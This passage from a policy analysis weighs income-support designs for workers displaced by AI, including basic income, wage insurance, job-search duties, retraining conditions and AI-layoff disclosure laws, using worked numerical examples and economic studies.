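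Blaming technology for job losses doesn't seem to make people much more generous. In *No Rage Against the Machines*, Zhang (2019) told Americans about the threat of automation and found that their policy preferences hardly changed. In *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, Di Tella and Rodrik (2020) described layoffs with various causes, including new technology, but only bad management made people want larger payments to the workers. In a 2018 poll by Gallup and Northeastern University, 48 percent of Americans supported a basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI. About 80 percent of supporters wanted companies to pay higher taxes for it, but fewer than half were willing to pay more themselves.

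These studies on technology predate the AI layoffs of the past three years. People who have seen a colleague lose her job to a chatbot may answer differently, so the results are weak evidence of how voters would respond now.

### Where AI executives and politicians stand

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, puts four measures ahead of basic income in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026): better tracking of job losses, wage insurance, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and training grants. He expects long-term income support to become necessary for much of the workforce only if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. He suggests that taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could pay for it.

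A framework that Anthropic published alongside the essay follows the same order. It prioritises more generous unemployment insurance if job losses are large but not unprecedented, and includes basic income as one possibility if unemployment exceeds anything seen before. This order fits the evidence on wage insurance fairly well, but leaves open who would decide that demand for labour had fallen permanently, and how soon they could know.

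Sam Altman of OpenAI has moved away from fixed cash payments. In 2024, TechSpot reported, he raised the idea of "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a share of an AI model's computing capacity to use, sell or give away. In April 2026 an OpenAI policy paper proposed a public wealth fund, partly funded by AI companies, that would pay its returns to citizens (Fortune called this the paper's most radical idea). A month later Altman told The Atlantic that he no longer believed in basic income as much as he once had. Weeks quotes him as preferring "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else".

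Altman's new position is a smaller change than it sounds, because a fund that pays everyone its returns and requires nothing in exchange would still be unconditional support. The main difference is that payments would rise and fall with the fund, so citizens would share the risk of an AI slump.

A national fund as large per person as Alaska's would need about $38 trillion. At the time of the 2025 dividend, Alaska's fund held about $83 billion for 740,000 residents, or $112,000 each, and there are some 340 million Americans. Under Alaska's old formula, the national fund would pay each person around $3,800 a year, or a little over $300 a month. Unless AI companies become far more valuable and hand over a large share of their stock, a fund started today would pay very little for many years.

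President Trump told reporters in June that he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public", according to Fortune, but he didn't describe a scheme. Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator in New York who has run for Congress, told Semafor that he wants direct payments that start automatically when economic indicators cross set thresholds. He would fund them through a tax on AI use and government stakes in AI companies. He calls this the AI Dividend, a name it shares with the charity scheme that began in March. Automatic triggers would avoid waiting for Congress during a crisis, but Congress could still let the payments stop later, as it did with the child tax credit.

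On the right, Ryan Bourne of the libertarian Cato Institute told Semafor that paying every American $1,000 a month would cost $3.7 trillion a year, about half the federal budget, to deal with mass unemployment that hasn't happened.

Critics on the left are more worried about who would control the money. Weeks argues that payments from private companies would make people dependent on corporations, and wants public legislation and progressive taxes instead. *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026), written for the basic income network BIEN, warns that a guaranteed payment could help AI companies win acceptance while they keep the profits. The Week's *Big Tech's answer for AI-driven job loss* cites a tactical objection from the journalist Oshan Jarow, who thinks supporters should stop tying basic income to AI forecasts because the industry's backing could disappear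 if the forecasts prove wrong.

Germany's conservative CDU, the governing party that helped tighten the duties in July, is now discussing basic income. At a digital summit on 2 November, a journalist asked Chancellor Friedrich Merz, the party's leader, whether AI would make one necessary. Merz said that he had always been reserved about the idea and saw its many disadvantages, but that AI would change work so fundamentally that Germany would have to think about many such questions. Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* (2026) took this as a hint of sympathy. Merz only declined to rule out a basic income, though that is still unusual for a CDU leader.

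Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister and a member of the same party, went further in October by keeping basic income under consideration as a response to upheaval from AI, according to *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen* (2026). Andrea Nahles, the head of the employment agency, expects a less drastic change. *AI, the Future of Work* (Mureithi, 2026) cites her forecast that AI could eliminate about 800,000 German jobs over 15 years while creating a similar number.

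The Germans haven't settled who would pay, either. For *Experten zerlegen Vorstoß zur KI-Steuer*, Kipper (2026) asked experts in October about taxing AI to support the social insurance system. They said the tax would miss the real cause of the system's problems, threaten medium-sized firms and make Germany less competitive.

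## Conditions when jobs are scarce

Much of the political interest in basic income comes from the fear that AI will leave too few jobs. A shortage of jobs would also weaken the case for a duty to look for work, because that duty raises employment only if the extra search fills jobs that would otherwise stay empty. In France, helping some jobseekers came partly at the expense of others, especially where work was hard to find. Search and training still matter if only some occupations have stopped hiring, but if most have, a duty to search mainly changes who gets the remaining jobs.

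### A hundred jobseekers, and ninety openings or forty

Suppose Ruth, the call-centre worker, lives in a town with 100 unemployed people. Fifty of them are applying for jobs and fifty have given up. Each applicant sends one application a month to an opening picked at random, and each employer with any applicants hires one of them. Some openings attract several people and others nobody, so some jobs stay empty even though people are out of work. With V openings and A applicants, the expected result is:

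jobs filled = V × [1 − (1 − 1/V)^A]

The term (1 − 1/V)^A is the chance that nobody applies for a particular opening. The town then introduces a job-search requirement, and the fifty people who had given up looking start applying.

| Rounded to whole jobs | 90 openings | 40 openings |
|---|---|---|
| Filled with 50 applicants | 39 | 29 |
| Filled with 100 applicants | 61 | 37 |
| Extra jobs filled | 22 | 8 |
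| Jobs that the 50 new applicants get | 30 | 18 |
| Jobs that the original 50 lose | 8 | 10 |

An evaluator who followed only the new applicants would credit the duty with 30 jobs when there are 90 openings and 18 when there are 40. The true gains are 22 and 8, because about a quarter of the new applicants' jobs in the first case, and more than half in the second, would otherwise have gone to someone else.

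Pushing people to search still more achieves even less. When 100 people are already applying for 40 openings, only about three openings stay empty. One more applicant would have a 37 percent chance of getting a job, but only an 8 percent chance of picking an opening that nobody else had applied for, so about four-fifths of that person's chance comes at another jobseeker's expense. With 90 openings, the figures are 60 and 33 percent, so the share that comes at another jobseeker's expense is a little under half.

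This affects whether the duty saves more than it costs. Suppose a month of checks and advice costs 200 per person, and each extra job filled saves the agency a month's benefit of 1,500. Bringing in one more applicant then saves about 490 on average when there are 90 openings, but only 120 when there are 40.

The example assumes a fixed number of openings, which is reasonable over a month but not over several years. Employers may create more jobs when recruiting is easy, and competition for work may hold down wages, which would also encourage hiring. Only evidence from real labour markets can show how much crowding out remains.

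### Jobseekers who got no help

Ordinary trials can miss crowding out, so in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) used two lotteries. The first set the share of eligible jobseekers to help in each of 235 French labour markets, such as cities, at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. The second chose which individuals in each place would get the help. The help was a job placement service for young, educated people.

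The towns where nobody got help show what would have happened without the programme. Suppose 40 percent of jobseekers there find work. In towns where half get help, 44 percent of those with help find work and 38 percent of those without it do. Comparing only these two groups would give an estimated gain of 6 percentage points. Compared with the towns where nobody got help, however, the helped group gains 4 points and the others lose 2, so employment among all jobseekers rises by only 1 point.

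Crépon and colleagues found that people assigned to the service were more likely to have a stable job after eight months than those who were not. But the gains didn't last, and they came partly at the expense of eligible jobseekers who got no help. This crowding out was strongest in weak labour markets and where jobseekers competed mainly with other educated workers. The programme seems to have had very little net benefit.

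The trial tested help with finding work, and a requirement to search could have a different effect. It could crowd out fewer other job seekers if it mainly reaches people who weren't searching at all, or more if it mainly adds applications for jobs that already have plenty. The finding about educated workers is a bad sign for people like Daniel, the actuary, because if AI displaces many professionals at once, they'll be competing with each other for similar work.

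A Danish study with a weaker design reached a similar conclusion. *Estimating equilibrium effects of job search assistance* (Muller, van der Klaauw and colleagues, 2018) examined an activation programme for unemployed workers that ran in only some regions. According to a Tinbergen Institute summary, nonparticipants in those regions found jobs more slowly after the programme began, relative to workers elsewhere. The regions weren't chosen at random, so another local change could explain part of the slowdown.

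The Danish researchers then used a model of the labour market to estimate that a large roll-out would make society worse off, whereas a standard cost-benefit analysis showed a net benefit. The standard method compares participants with non-participants, so any harm to non-participants makes the programme look better. The American trials of search rules in normal labour markets may have the same bias, since their comparison groups also lived in the same areas as the people facing the rules.

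### When a higher benefit costs fewer jobs

Crowding out also changes how generous benefits should be. Economists usually treat unemployment insurance as a trade-off: a higher benefit protects people who lose their jobs, but gives them less reason to search. Landais, Michaillat and Saez (2016), in *A Macroeconomic Approach to Optimal Unemployment Insurance*, added employers' hiring to this calculation. Their formula for the best replacement rate has two parts, the standard trade-off (B) and a correction for the state of the labour market:

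R = B + W × E ÷ (1 + εᶠ)

B = (l ÷ εᵐ) × (ΔU ÷ w) × [1 ÷ U′(cᵉ) − 1 ÷ U′(cᵘ)]

W = 1 − εᴹ ÷ εᵐ

E = ΔU ÷ (φ × w) + (1 + εᶠ) × R − [η ÷ (1 − η)] × τ(θ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R | Replacement rate: the share of a new wage that a jobseeker gives up in lost benefit and tax |
| B | The best rate if only insurance and search incentives mattered |
| W | Whether higher benefits make the labour market tighter (positive) or slacker (negative) |
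| E | Whether a tighter labour market would make people better off (positive) or worse off (negative) |
| l | Share of workers with a job |
| w | Wage |
| cᵉ, cᵘ | What an employed and an unemployed person can consume |
| U(c), U′(c) | Satisfaction from consuming c, and the extra satisfaction from slightly more |
| ΔU | U(cᵉ) − U(cᵘ), the gain in satisfaction from having a job |
| εᵐ | Percentage rise in unemployment when ΔU falls by 1 percent and tightness stays the same |
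| εᴹ | The same rise once tightness has adjusted |
| εᶠ | Percentage fall in search effort when the chance of a job per unit of effort falls by 1 percent |
| φ | Harmonic mean of U′(cᵉ) and U′(cᵘ), weighted by the shares in and out of work |
| θ | Tightness: vacancies divided by total search effort |
| η | Percentage fall in the chance of filling a vacancy when θ rises by 1 percent |
| τ(θ) | Number of employees recruiting for each one producing goods |

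B is higher when losing a job cuts people's consumption a lot, and lower when benefits strongly discourage search.

In Ruth's town, when one of 100 applicants for 40 openings stops searching, that person gives up a 37 percent chance of a job. Total employment falls by only 0.08 jobs, because another applicant usually fills the opening. The ratio εᴹ ÷ εᵐ is then roughly 0.08 ÷ 0.37, or 0.22, and W is 0.78. With 90 openings, W is about 0.46. Landais and colleagues call this effect, in which people who search less improve other applicants' chances, the rat-race channel.

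E is positive when having a job is worth a lot to people compared with the effort firms put into recruiting. That is likely in a slump, when firms can fill a post with little effort. If W and E are both positive, the best benefit is higher than B, even though raising it increases unemployment somewhat. At B, the gain from better insurance exactly offsets the loss from weaker search, so the improvement in other people's chances of finding work makes a higher benefit worthwhile.

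If higher benefits instead let workers hold out for more pay, firms may create fewer jobs. W could then be negative, and the formula would give a lower benefit in a slump. A companion paper, Landais, Michaillat and Saez (2018), concludes that the evidence favours the rat-race channel, so benefits should be more generous in slumps and less generous in booms, though it acknowledges some uncertainty in the evidence.

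The model doesn't include a duty to search for work because it assumes the government can't observe how hard people look. But a duty is another way to make people search more, so it should lose value for the same reason. Some checking would still be useful when jobs are scarce. In Tacoma, checks may have stopped some people from claiming after they had gone back to work, and that benefit doesn't depend on the number of openings.

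### If only some occupations stop hiring

Jobs can be scarce in one occupation and plentiful in another. Suppose a town has 100 former call-centre workers and only 10 call-centre openings, while its hospitals and care homes have 60 openings and 30 qualified applicants. At least 30 of those care jobs will stay empty however hard the call-centre workers search in their old field. If 30 of the workers train for care work, they can fill those jobs without taking one from anyone else.

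If jobs are scarce in call centres but not in other occupations, requiring five call-centre applications a week would achieve little, but requiring a wider search or offering training could raise employment. With American unemployment at 4 percent, a shortage limited to some occupations is a more realistic description of the present than a general one. The best evidence that workers can move to other kinds of work comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, which helped workers in high-unemployment areas change industry.

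Retraining can also crowd out other workers. If all 100 people train for the 30 unfilled care jobs, 70 will either end up without a job or take one from somebody else. AI may start doing the work they are training for before they finish the course. Some people will also find changing occupation much harder than others. Daniel may be able to move into financial planning, but he is unlikely to earn 8,000 a month as a care worker. These problems are reasons to check which occupations have unfilled posts before requiring anyone to train.

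### Insurance for a transition, a dividend for a lasting shortage

In an essay for a Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) collection, Marinescu designed her two schemes for different scenarios because nobody knows how long the shortage will last. If AI raises unemployment only briefly, she would focus on replacing lost income and helping people move to other sectors through the time-limited AI Adjustment Insurance. If AI leaves large numbers of people permanently without work, she would prioritize a guaranteed income over promoting employment, and the government would raise the small universal Digital Dividend.

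Retraining and wage insurance are most useful when people can find other jobs, which fits the evidence on crowding out. Starting the dividend early would put a system for paying everyone in place before it was needed, although Alaska's experience suggests that this wouldn't guarantee the size of the payment.

The proposal is weakest in the period between the two scenarios. Suppose Ruth receives 1,500 a month in insurance and 100 from the dividend. If her insurance runs out before the government has raised the dividend, her income falls from 1,600 to 100. To prevent this, the government would need to extend the insurance or raise the dividend in time, and it would need statistics that can trigger the change. A larger dividend also wouldn't replace the insurance for well-paid workers such as Daniel.

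### Basic income and the incentive to automate

Income support could also affect how many jobs firms choose to automate. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) examines this for several policies. In its model, a firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but the worker then spends less, and all the firms in the sector share that loss of sales. Each firm therefore automates more than would be best for the firms as a group.

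Their illustrative values can be scaled to a worker who costs 100 and an AI system that does the same task for 30, a saving of 70. Displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half of any income in the sector. Replacing one worker thus reduces sales by half of 70, or 35. With seven firms, the one that automates bears only 5 of that loss:

gain to the firm from automating a task = 70 − 5 = 65

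gain to all seven firms = 70 − 35 = 35

The difficulty cost of automating a task rises steadily from 0 for the easiest task to 100 for the hardest. Each firm stops when this cost matches its gain, so it automates 65 percent of its tasks. The firms would make more profit if they all stopped at 35 percent, but any one of them would gain by going further.

| Policy | Tasks that firms automate | Best for the firms as a group | Gap, in points |
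|---|---|---|---|
| No extra support | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Basic income | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Transfers that raise recovered pay to 60% | 67% | 50% | 17 |
| Tax of 30 on each automated task | 35% | 35% | 0 |

A basic income raises everyone's spending by the same amount whether or not a firm automates, so it doesn't change the firm's decision. Payments only to displaced workers replace some of the spending lost to layoffs, which reduces the harm. But they don't slow automation, and in this example firms automate slightly more because they lose fewer sales with each layoff. The gap between how much firms automate and how much is worthwhile still narrows, because the worthwhile amount rises by more. A tax equal to the loss that a firm's automation imposes on its rivals closes the gap completely.

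The model's useful result for choosing conditions is that targeting, meaning who is eligible for support, matters. The model includes no duty to search or train. Severance pay with no duties and wage insurance that requires a job both count as targeted support, so the result gives no reason to prefer one over the other. However, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn that generous transfers may weaken people's incentive to retrain.

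The model also depends on strong assumptions. It covers one sector and one period, all firms are identical, and in the basic version their owners spend none of their profits in the sector. The gap narrows if owners spend more there or if wages can fall, and it disappears if displaced workers soon find equally well-paid jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the clearest sign of the problem would be falling profits alongside mass layoffs, and that displacement hasn't yet reached the necessary scale. They also stress that they aren't judging every kind of basic income. A government might want one to protect people from poverty even if it leaves automation unchanged.

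### Who owns the machines

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares an economy in which people remain essential for some tasks with one in which AI can do every essential task. In the first, workers move into the remaining human tasks, where their labour is scarce and well paid, and wages stay a stable share of national income. In the second, the share going to wages shrinks towards zero, and nearly all income goes to the owners of physical capital such as computer chips and robots.

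The model contains no conduct conditions, but its two economies differ in whether a duty to train would serve an economic purpose. Training can lead to a well-paid job if people remain essential for some tasks. Otherwise, the duty has no economic purpose, however well the agency runs it.

Growiec and colleagues find that a basic income is neutral for inequality on its own and that its effect depends on who pays for it. Suppose a worker earns 1,000 a month and an owner of capital receives 9,000. Giving each another 1,000 leaves the gap at 8,000. If a 20 percent tax on the owner's income pays for equal transfers instead, each person gets 900, and the gap falls to 6,200. "Neutral" is a little misleading, since even without the tax, the payment doubles the worker's income and cuts the ratio of the owner's income to the worker's from nine to five. But a real government has to fund the payments,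 so the point about funding is sound.

In their analysis, the policies that work best are a basic income funded by taxes on capital and "universal basic capital", which gives everyone a right to a share of capital income. People must not be able to sell these rights, or ownership could become concentrated again. Payments from universal basic capital grow automatically as capital grows, while a basic income needs a rule linking it to capital income. A tax on AI use (sometimes called a token tax) could reduce inequality at first, but its revenue would shrink relative to the economy as AI software became abundant and hardware took most of the income.

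These conclusions give the direction of effects but not their size, because the model doesn't specify how people save or how markets work. It also assumes that AI remains under human control. Growiec and colleagues warn that owners could move capital abroad to avoid the tax unless countries cooperate.

### The cost from 5 to 30 percent out of work

The designs respond differently to job loss, as the table shows for a hypothetical country with 100 million workers and an average wage of 3,000 a month. Benefits last as long as people are out of work, and a flat tax on wages pays for them. The table gives the yearly cost in billions, excluding administration, with the necessary tax rate in brackets.

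| Monthly payment | 5% out of work | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to each person out of work | 60 (1.8%) | 120 (3.7%) | 240 (8.3%) | 360 (14.3%) |
| 1,500 to each person out of work | 90 (2.6%) | 180 (5.6%) | 360 (12.5%) | 540 (21.4%) |
| The same 1,500, plus 100 to everyone | 210 (6.1%) | 300 (9.3%) | 480 (16.7%) | 660 (26.2%) |
| 1,000 to everyone | 1,200 (35.1%) | 1,200 (37.0%) | 1,200 (41.7%) | 1,200 (47.6%) |

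The second row is insurance at half the average wage, and the third adds a small dividend, as in Marinescu's plan. When the share of people out of work rises from 5 to 30 percent, the cost of the insurance rises sixfold, but the tax rate needed to fund it rises eightfold because fewer people are earning wages to tax. AI Frontiers warns of the same problem for existing social insurance. A 26-week limit would hold down the cost, but it would leave people with nothing when jobs are hardest to find.

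Wage insurance pays only people who find work. Paying 5 million people 500 a month would cost 30 billion a year. In a severe job shortage, fewer people would qualify, so spending could fall just as need increased.

When 5 percent of people are out of work, paying everyone 1,000 a month costs 20 times as much as paying only those without work, and when 30 percent are, it costs a little over three times as much. These ratios overstate the difference because workers receive the universal payment as well as paying for it. At 30 percent out of work, a worker on the average wage pays 1,429 a month in tax for the universal payment and gets 1,000 back, for a net cost of 429, which is the same as the tax that worker would pay for the targeted payment.

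The two designs differ more for people on other wages. The table shows participation tax rates when 30 percent are out of work.

| New monthly wage | 1,000 only to people out of work | 1,000 to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 114% | 48% |
| 3,000 | 48% | 48% |
| 8,000 | 27% | 48% |

Under the targeted payment, someone who takes a job at 1,000 a month ends up worse off. The universal payment avoids this, but someone who returns to a job at Daniel's old salary keeps much less of it. A targeted payment that shrinks gradually as earnings rise would fall between the two.

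A wage tax is also a poor way to fund either design if AI moves income from workers to owners. *Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income* (Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger, 2025) proposes that individuals receive more income from capital in response to such a shift. A tax on spending is another option. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes Andrew Yang's plan to pay every American adult $1,000 a month, funded by a value-added tax.

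A tax on profits could cover part of the cost. If AI replaces 25 million workers, raising the share out of work from 5 to 30 percent, firms stop paying 900 billion a year in wages. If the AI costs 30 percent as much as the workers did, as in the layoff model, and the rest becomes profit, profits rise by 630 billion. A 50 percent tax on that increase would raise 315 billion. This would cover the extra 300 billion for the flat targeted payment but not the extra 450 billion for the insurance, and it would cover only about a quarter of the cost of paying everyone. If competition turns the savings into lower prices instead, the tax will raise less, but each payment will buy more.

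## Defining conditions when many tasks are automated

When income support has conditions, someone has to supply proof that each claimant meets them, and officials have to check it. AI weakens several of the usual proofs. Employers seldom tell the authorities that AI caused a layoff, software can write a week's job applications in minutes, and a training course may teach a skill that AI takes over before the course ends. Conditions work better when they depend on facts that officials can look up, such as a wage or the number of vacancies nearby.

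### Asking employers whether AI did it

In March 2025 New York's labour department added a question to the form that companies file before a mass layoff, asking whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reports that more than 160 companies filed in a little over a year, and none ticked the box. The companies included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, according to HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026).

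If 2 percent of companies had cut jobs because of AI and been willing to say so, the chance that none of the 160 forms would be ticked is about 4 percent. Employers are more open in their job-cut announcements. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 of the cuts they announced nationwide in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21 percent of the total.

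The form may be part of the reason. National Law Review notes that the form doesn't define automation, and that employers may not know whether they have to answer or whether AI must be the only cause. California's new law is clearer. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), an employer must declare when AI or other automation caused a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part". It must also list the jobs lost, the tasks the technology will take over and the type of system. Connecticut has had a disclosure rule since October.

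The California rule applies only to sites with at least 75 staff, and a layoff counts only if 50 or more people lose their jobs within 30 days. The law requires the state to publish the notices but doesn't require it to check whether they are true, which keeps the cost down. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026) put the cost of an earlier draft at $1.8 million to set up and at least $400,000 a year to run.

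Whether employers attribute layoffs to AI will depend on the consequences of saying so. At present, those are bad publicity and a longer form. A bill pending in New York would require firms with 50 or more staff to give workers displaced by AI 90 days of continued employment, equivalent wages or retraining. Many firms would presumably give another reason for the layoffs. If taxpayers paid for the support instead, an employer could help its former staff by blaming AI even when sales had simply fallen.

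A federal bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would make large companies and federal agencies report AI layoffs every quarter. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Unveil Bill Requiring AI Layoff Reporting* adds that the reports would cover positions left unfilled because of AI. These figures could help track trends even if many reports were wrong, as long as the errors stayed consistent over time. But if eligibility for income support depended on the reports, a single error could lose Ruth, the call-centre worker, her whole benefit.

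### Three people with different proof

Colin, a hypothetical freelance copywriter, has lost most of his clients to AI. Hannah graduated last year and can't get a first office job because firms have stopped hiring juniors. A government could test in three ways whether AI caused their difficulties and Ruth's.

| Proof of cause | Ruth, laid off | Colin, freelance | Hannah, never hired |
|---|---|---|---|
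| Employer's notice, on California's terms | Yes, if the layoff is large enough and her employer admits the cause | No, he isn't an employee | No, she had no job to lose |
| List of exposed occupations | Yes, if her job is on it | Yes, if he can prove his trade | Only if her degree counts as an occupation |
| Her or his own account | Yes | Yes; tax returns can show the fall in income | Yes; she has only rejections to show |

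Lawmakers considered cases like Hannah's. CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) shows that earlier drafts of the California law would have required employers to report when AI led them to stop hiring for a position. The final version requires only a study of such cases by January 2028. The study's definition includes firms that stop contracting for a type of work, so it could also cover Colin's former clients. But even a published notice would show only that a firm had stopped hiring, not that it would otherwise have hired Hannah.

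An occupation list avoids asking the employer, and researchers have already scored occupations by their exposure to AI. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023) counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. It estimated that about 80 percent of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent had at least half. A scheme could therefore cover most workers or about one in five, depending on the cutoff. Some of the workers covered may not be displaced, since they may keep their jobs and use the time saved to get more done.

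Any list of workers displaced by AI would inevitably include people who lost their jobs for other reasons. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones. If AI caused all of that fall, about 13 of every 100 young people who would otherwise have had such jobs don't. Officials could not identify those 13 people, because the evidence is about the group.

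Accepting people's own accounts, as the AI Dividend charity seems to, would cover all three but invite false claims. In 2020 the United States began paying freelancers and others who declared that the pandemic had cost them work. At first they didn't have to provide documents showing that they had worked, but Congress added that requirement in December. The Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion across all the pandemic unemployment programmes, or 11 to 15 percent of what they paid. Checks on identity and past earnings can prevent much of this fraud, but they can't show why a client stopped calling Colin.

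The simplest solution is to support workers regardless of why they lost a job or income. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* favours a stronger safety net for workers who lose a job "for any reason". A government could then use records to check for a layoff or a large fall in income, and Ruth and Colin would qualify. Hannah would need a separate allowance for people without a work record, because a rule based on lost earnings can't cover someone who has never had any.

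### Suitable work in a shrinking occupation

The suitable-work test, which lets claimants refuse jobs outside their training and experience, gets harder to apply as an occupation shrinks. An official has to judge what work the claimant can do, what it should pay and whether any such jobs are left.

Some American rules settle this by abruptly widening the range of jobs a claimant must accept. In North Carolina, any job paying 120 percent of the weekly benefit counts as suitable after ten weeks. If Ruth's benefit were 1,500 a month, she would have to accept a job paying 1,800, or 60 percent of her old pay. Daniel, the actuary, would do worse because most states cap the benefit. With a cap of 2,000 a month, he would have to accept a job paying 2,400, or 30 percent of his old pay.

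Under the federal rule for extended benefits, the extra weeks available when unemployment is high, the work a claimant must accept depends on their prospects in their own occupation. Claimants who can show that those prospects are good keep the usual protection. Everyone else must take any work they are capable of that meets certain minimum standards of pay. The rule is right to consider occupational prospects, but it requires an experienced actuary whose prospects are poor to accept almost any job.

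A more gradual rule could lower the minimum acceptable wage in steps, for example from 90 percent of the old wage in the first three months to 80 percent in the next three and 70 percent after that. Ruth's minimum would fall from 2,700 to 2,400 and then 2,100, and Daniel's from 7,200 to 6,400 and then 5,600. If wage insurance covered half the gap between her old and new wages, Ruth's income in a job at 2,100 would rise to 2,550. Officials can check a wage easily, but they would still have to judge whether she could do the job, and they can't easily tell whether someone failed an interview on purpose. A rule based only on pay would punish people who can't manage the commute or the physical work.

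The number of hours claimants must seek also matters if AI reduces the hours many jobs offer. Senator Ron Wyden's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would stop states from refusing people benefits only because they want part-time work. Claimants would have to seek at least 20 hours a week or half their usual hours, whichever is less.

### Counting applications that software can write

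Job application quotas used to be a rough measure of a claimant's effort. If a careful application takes 45 minutes, five take nearly four hours. An AI agent can now send five in a few minutes, and the claimant's log would look the same whether she had chosen the employers carefully or never read the adverts.

*The New York Times* reported in June 2025 that job applications on LinkedIn had risen by more than 45 percent in a year, to about 11,000 a minute. AI is probably not the only cause, since people also apply for more jobs when the job market is weaker. Giella describes employers using AI to score and reject CVs before anyone reads them, while applicants use it to tailor what they send. A claimant could therefore meet a quota of job applications without a person writing or reading any of them.

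This can harm people who search seriously. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied cover letters on a website for freelance work. Before AI could write them, a letter tailored to the job was a sign of a good worker, and employers paid attention to it. Afterwards, employers could learn little from one. In a simulated market where written applications carry no such information, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. The study covered short freelance jobs, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

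American policy is nevertheless moving towards higher quotas. CBS News' *Trump administration proposes stricter work search rules to qualify for unemployment benefits* reports a proposal of November 2026 that would require claimants in every state to make at least five different work searches a week. Many states now require two or three, and only four require five. The Labor Department says a national minimum would make the rules more consistent and strengthen people's attachment to the labour market. But if every search were an application, raising the requirement from two to five would send employers another 3 million applications a week for every million claimants.

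In the Maryland trial, requiring more employer contacts shortened claims, but in the 1990s each contact took some effort. A quota may now catch mainly people who forget to fill in the log, or who look for work through friends and former colleagues. Meetings are harder to automate, and in the American trials, enforcing attendance at a review meeting had more effect than checking whether people searched. Staff could also use the meeting to discuss which jobs were realistic. An adviser would learn more from discussing two well-chosen applications with a claimant than from reading a list of fifty.

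### Courses that may go out of date

Politicians like training as a condition. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* reports that many recent congressional bills on AI and jobs would create training programmes. Attendance is easy to check, but it doesn't show that the course was worth taking. A provider paid for each student it enrols has little reason to turn away those who won't benefit. Fixed class hours can also exclude people who care for someone at home.

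Brookings' *Ways to help workers suffering from AI-related job losses* (2025) suggests tax credits for firms that retrain laid-off staff, and tax-deferred accounts that workers could spend on courses. The credits would leave much of the choice of training to employers, who know what skills they need but may have no reason to train Ruth for a job elsewhere. Workers would choose their own courses with the accounts, but while Daniel could save a useful sum and get a large tax break, Hannah has no earnings to save.

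A counsellor could choose the course instead, but may not want to. In an American trial of training grants in the early 2000s, with about 8,000 jobseekers, some counsellors were told to steer people towards courses with a high return. Most were reluctant to overrule anyone's choice. The jobseekers assigned to this approach later earned more than those who got lighter guidance, but they could also get larger grants, so the trial can't show that the steering helped.

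*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compared people on publicly funded American training courses from 2012 to 2023 with similar people who got only job-search help. Training raised the earnings of workers from AI-exposed occupations, though by about 25 percent less than it did for other workers. Among the exposed workers, those who trained for jobs that use AI heavily gained 29 percent less than those who chose more general training, so requiring everyone to take an AI course would be a mistake.

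The comparison isn't randomized, and people who sign up for a course may be more determined than those who don't. The gains also came mainly from the latest years, when employers were short of staff. They may be smaller if AI makes jobs scarce.

AI may take over a skill while people are still training in it. If the chance of that is one in five each year, a skill has a 64 percent chance of surviving a two-year course and an 89 percent chance of surviving a six-month one. That favours short courses, although in the Trade Adjustment Assistance research the gains faded in the states with short training. A sensible rule would let people switch courses without a sanction when hiring collapses in the occupation they are training for, and would extend their benefit to cover the new course. Otherwise Ruth might have to finish a useless course to keep her income.

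Wyden's bill would pay people while they retrain. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes up to 26 extra weeks of benefits for workers displaced by technological change, but also cites a report of support lasting up to two years. To qualify, workers would have to retrain and have lost their jobs because of technological change, so Ruth might lose the money because her employer blamed weak sales. The bill has little chance of passing because the Democrats don't control the Senate.

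### Atkinson's participation income

The British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed letting people qualify for income support through many activities besides job search and training. In *The Case for a Participation Income* (1996), he argued that supporters of basic income might have to compromise to get it adopted. He would still pay individuals without an income test, but require them to contribute to society.

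People could qualify through a job or self-employment, approved study or training, caring for a child or a frail or disabled relative, or approved voluntary work. People who were unemployed and available for work, ill, disabled or past pension age would also qualify. In his 2015 book *Inequality*, Atkinson suggested that the activities should add up to about 35 hours a week. Ruth could qualify by looking after her mother, Colin by continuing to write for his remaining clients and Hannah by volunteering while she applied for jobs.

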